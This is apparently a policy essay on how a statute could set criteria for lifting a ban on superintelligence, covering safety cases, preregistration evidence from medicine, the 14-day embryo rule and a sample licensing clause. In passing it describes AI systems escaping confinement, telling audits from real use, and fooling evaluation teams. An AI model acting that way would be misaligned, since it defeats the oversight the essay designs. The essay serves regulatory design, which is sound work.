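Test results need an argument to connect them to the claim that a system is safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines a safety case as "an assessable argument that shows how risks have been minimised to an appropriate level". The paper discusses two ways to make such an argument about an AI system with the wrong goals. A developer can argue that the system couldn't cause a given harm even if it tried (inability), or that the safeguards would stop it (control).

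A superintelligence would be able to cause almost any harm, so its developer would mostly have to rely on controlling it, or on evidence that it is not inclined to cause harm.

The developer should also list the conditions that would defeat the argument, which engineers call defeaters. A useful defeater is specific enough that an outsider could tell whether it had been met.

| Claim in the safety case | Evidence for it | Defeater |
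|---|---|---|
| The system can't leave its computers | Proofs about the software that confines it, and attempts by outside teams to break out | Any system of equal or lower ability escapes from the same setup |
| Auditors would notice a hidden goal | A blind trial on known systems | The system can tell audits from real use |
| Operators can shut it down in time | Unannounced drills | A drill fails, or takes longer than the system would need to do serious damage |

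Listing in advance the results that would defeat the safety case constrains both sides. A developer who put a failed drill on the list can't later dismiss one as unimportant. An opponent who discovers a new worry has to show why it belongs on the list before treating it as fatal to the case.

Opponents could still insist on a list of defeaters so long that no system would pass. If a safe system has an independent 5% chance of triggering each of 20 defeaters, 64% of safe systems will trigger at least one. The regulator should therefore respond to most defeaters with an inquiry, and reserve automatic refusal for the few that safe systems almost never trigger. It could estimate how often safe systems trigger each defeater by checking the list against the reference systems.

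### Who may change the criterion, and what happens if nobody decides

Some parts of a criterion will need correcting, and the people who correct them will often know which verdict a correction makes more likely. One protection is to divide the work between the legislature and a technical body. The legislature could keep control of the risk limit, the starting probability and the share of experts who must agree, since these are partly value judgements, while the technical body could replace individual tests.

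The technical body should have to show that a new test works better than the old one on the same known systems. It should make this comparison without seeing how any system awaiting approval has scored, because early commitment removed the bias in *Constructed Criteria*. A year's notice would give critics time to repeat the comparison, and applications already submitted could continue under the old test.

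If researchers discover that systems can cheat on a test, the regulator needs to be able to suspend the test immediately, rather than wait as long as a year. But a suspension that nobody has to justify could become permanent, so each suspension should lapse after a few months unless the regulator publishes evidence that the problem remains.

The drafters also have to decide what happens if the regulator never reaches a verdict. If the ban then expires, supporters of development only have to prevent a decision to end it, for instance by cutting the regulator's funding or boycotting its panel. If the ban continues, opponents can use the same tactics to keep it in place. The word "thereafter" in the whaling moratorium gave opponents of whaling this advantage.

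No default is neutral, but the risk limit can help in choosing one. Without a verdict, the only available estimate of the risk is the statute's starting estimate. If that estimate is above the limit, as a 50% probability would be, ending the ban by default contradicts the limit. Continuing the ban is therefore the more consistent choice for anyone who thinks superintelligence needs a safety test.

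Developers would then need protection against endless delay. A missed deadline could transfer the decision to another body, such as the legislature, which would have to hold a recorded vote. Opponents could still win that vote, but they would have to defend their refusal publicly instead of winning because a committee never met.

### How well advance commitments hold

Medicine has the most experience of making researchers commit in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large, publicly funded American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Before publication, researchers had registered all of the later trials but none of the earlier ones. Registration required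 them to declare which outcome was the main one.

Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers could have chosen the main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the trials might have looked successful. A minister who can choose among many safety tests after seeing the scores has the same freedom.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall, because much else changed around 2000, including the quality of ordinary heart care. Another reason for caution is that 18 of the 25 later trials they list received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened. Most of these were probably under way before anyone could register them, so the comparison isn't really between trials with and without a commitment from the start.

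Psychology papers show a similar contrast. *An Excess of Positive Results* compares ordinary papers with registered reports, which journals review and agree to publish before the results exist. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but in only 44% of 71 registered reports. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, but a 96% success rate is hard to believe in any case.

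The details of a commitment seem to matter more than the act of making one. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, studied 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in leading economics journals. They found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until the result is statistically significant). Registration did seem to help when the researchers had also written a detailed analysis plan. By analogy, a promise to use "rigorous tests agreed in advance" would achieve little if the statute didn't specify how to score them.

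People also break detailed commitments, often without consequences. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. In 58 of the 67 trials, the reported outcomes differed from those the researchers had promised to report. Researchers reported only 76% of main outcomes correctly, and added 365 new outcomes without saying that they were new.

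Goldacre and colleagues counted a change as correct if the researchers admitted it, so honest revisions don't count against the trials in these figures. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. Two journals rejected every letter, although all five had endorsed the reporting rules that the trials had broken.

A wider review, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), estimates that 29% to 37% of studies changed at least one main outcome. It couldn't separate disclosed changes from hidden ones, so some may have been proper.

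Trial registration still let Goldacre and colleagues detect outcome switching by comparing each paper with a dated record. But finding a breach didn't get it corrected. A criterion for lifting the ban would need someone outside the regulator with the right to check the decision against the criterion's original text, and a court that could cancel a licence or refusal that didn't follow from that text.

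### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The British rule on embryo research is an example of a criterion that people found hard to reinterpret. In 1984 a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990.

Lord Hunt, who wants a moratorium on superintelligence, cited the Warnock committee and its 14-day limit on embryo research in a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 2026). He repeated another peer's point that scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days when the committee chose the limit. Some had managed longer, but none had reached 14 days. So the limit didn't stop anyone's experiment at the time, and nobody needed a particular definition to keep their experiment going.

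It is very hard to pass off a 16-day-old embryo as a 14-day-old one, and the British statute specifies that time in storage does not count toward the 14-day limit. When two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days in 2016, scientists who wanted to go further had to argue for changing the rule. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research openly revised its professional guidance, removing the limit from its list of prohibitions and recommending public discussion and case-by-case review. The revision did not change the British statute.

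The word "embryo" has been less reliable than the number. Scientists can now use stem cells to grow structures that resemble early embryos, without fertilising an egg, and it is debatable whether a rule written for embryos should cover them. An AI statute could have the same problem. Even if its test for "a superintelligent system" were excellent, a company could divide its system into several parts that each fell below the definition.

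Safety also has no measure as fixed as a count of days. The 14-day limit on embryo research roughly matches the appearance of the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's main axis, and better technology will not make the streak appear sooner. The closest equivalent in AI is a limit on the number of operations used in training. Operations are as easy to count as days, but the limit weakens as training becomes more efficient.

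### A sample clause

A lifting clause that follows the five steps might look like this:

> **(1)** The Safety Commission must license a named system if it finds that the system, built and run under the licence, and all systems already licensed together have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe within 20 years. "Catastrophe" means the death of more than a million people, or a permanent loss of human control over the system or over any national government. **(2)** The Commission may make this finding only if it meets three conditions. (a) The developer has submitted a safety case, and no defeater that requires refusal has occurred. (b) Three independent teams, each using a different kind of evidence, have cleared the system. In a blind trial within the past year, their methods must have cleared at most 4 of 181 flawed systems and at least 40 of 44 reference systems. (c) At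 least 60 of 90 experts agree that the evidence supports the finding, including at least 15 each from company researchers, AI safety specialists and other AI researchers. The Commission draws 30 experts from each group by lot. Before testing, each group publishes a result that would lead it to agree and one that would lead it to refuse. "Don't know" counts as not agreeing. **(3)** The Commission must decide within a year of receiving an application. If it does not, the prohibition continues, and the legislature must vote on the application within 60 days. **(4)** Only the legislature may change the figures in this clause. A change takes effect after a year and does not affect applications already submitted. The Commission may suspend an application or licence for six months if it publishes evidence of a new danger and states what evidence would answer it.

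A lawyer for either side could find weaknesses in this within an afternoon. Some of them are easy to repair.

| Weak point | How somebody could exploit it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed systems in the trial | Developers supply ones that are easy to catch | Each side supplies a full set, and the method must qualify on both |
| The list of safety specialists | Companies retrain their staff as specialists | Exclude anyone a developer has paid in the past three years |
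| The named system | The developer changes it after approval | Require new approval for any material change |
| "Receiving an application" | The Commission keeps calling the application incomplete | Allow one request for missing material, within 30 days |
| Six-month suspensions | The Commission announces a new danger twice a year | Require a vote of the legislature for a second suspension |
| No starting probability | The Commission starts from whatever figure gives the verdict it wants | Put the figure in the clause |

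Other weaknesses are harder to remove. A supporter of development would point out that the clause holds back many safe systems. If each team clears 80% of safe systems, only 51% will get through all three. Allowing retries would let more safe systems through, but it would also give unsafe systems more chances. The drafters could demand better tests, which would require a larger trial, or accept that about half of safe systems will have to wait.

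The drafters face an even sharper choice when they set the panel's voting rules. In the invented group of experts, 80% of company staff, 50% of other academics and 20% of safety specialists said "safe". A panel with the same split would have 45 members in favour, so the application would fail. The minimum for each group means that sixteen specialists could block an application that all the other experts supported. Without that minimum, the 60 other members could approve a system without any specialist's support. A minimum of ten would be a compromise, but there is no correct number.

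An opponent of development would attack the evidence. All 225 systems in the trial are weaker than the one under review, and a superintelligence might fool three teams as easily as one. If so, the teams' results aren't independent, and the calculation behind the clause is wrong. This is the most serious objection to the clause. The Commission could reduce the problem by requiring at least one kind of evidence that doesn't depend on the system's behaviour, such as a proof about the software that confines it. If no such evidence exists when a developer applies, the Commission should refuse, because the condition in 2(b) has not been met.

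### Objections to fixing criteria in advance

No list of tests can include a danger that nobody has imagined, and the suspension power in the sample clause helps only if somebody notices the danger in time. Legislators could also reserve part of the risk limit for unknown dangers. For example, they could require the risks from known dangers to total less than one in 2,000, which is half the limit. The size of the reserve would be a guess, but an explicit guess is better than assuming that unknown dangers add no risk.

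Developers will train their systems to pass any test they can predict. The statute can make this harder by specifying how questions are chosen instead of listing them. The regulator might draw questions at random from a large secret pool after the developer has submitted the final version of its system.

ControlAI's draft bill lets ministers set test thresholds that count as evidence of a dangerous improvement, "but not conclusive evidence". A regulator with the same discretion over a criterion for lifting a ban could reject a pass that looked coached, but also an honest pass that it didn't like. A fair compromise would be to let a regulator that suspects coaching do no more than order a second test with new questions, and to make it accept that result.

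Some disagreements are about values, and more precise drafting can't resolve them. Two people may agree about every experiment, but one would accept a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and the other only one in 100 million. Under the sample clause, they would argue in the legislature about what the limit should be, and the experts would judge only whether a system met it. Someone who thinks humanity should never build even a safe superintelligence would still object, and should vote for a permanent ban.

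Scott Alexander and Max Tegmark both argued that people can call for a ban before the definitions are settled. They are right about a public statement, which would attract far fewer signatures if it had to specify 181 flawed systems. There is also a reasonable argument for settling a statute's definitions later, because tests written for today's models may be useless for a superintelligence.

Only some parts of a criterion depend on the technology. Legislators could choose the risk limit, the panel, the default and the rules for revision now, while no company has a system waiting for approval. The technical body could write the tests later, as long as it finished before the regulator accepted its first application. Opponents of lifting the ban might then try to stop the technical body from finishing, so its deadline would need the same protection as the deadline for a verdict. If the body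 missed its deadline, the legislature would have to vote on a set of tests itself.
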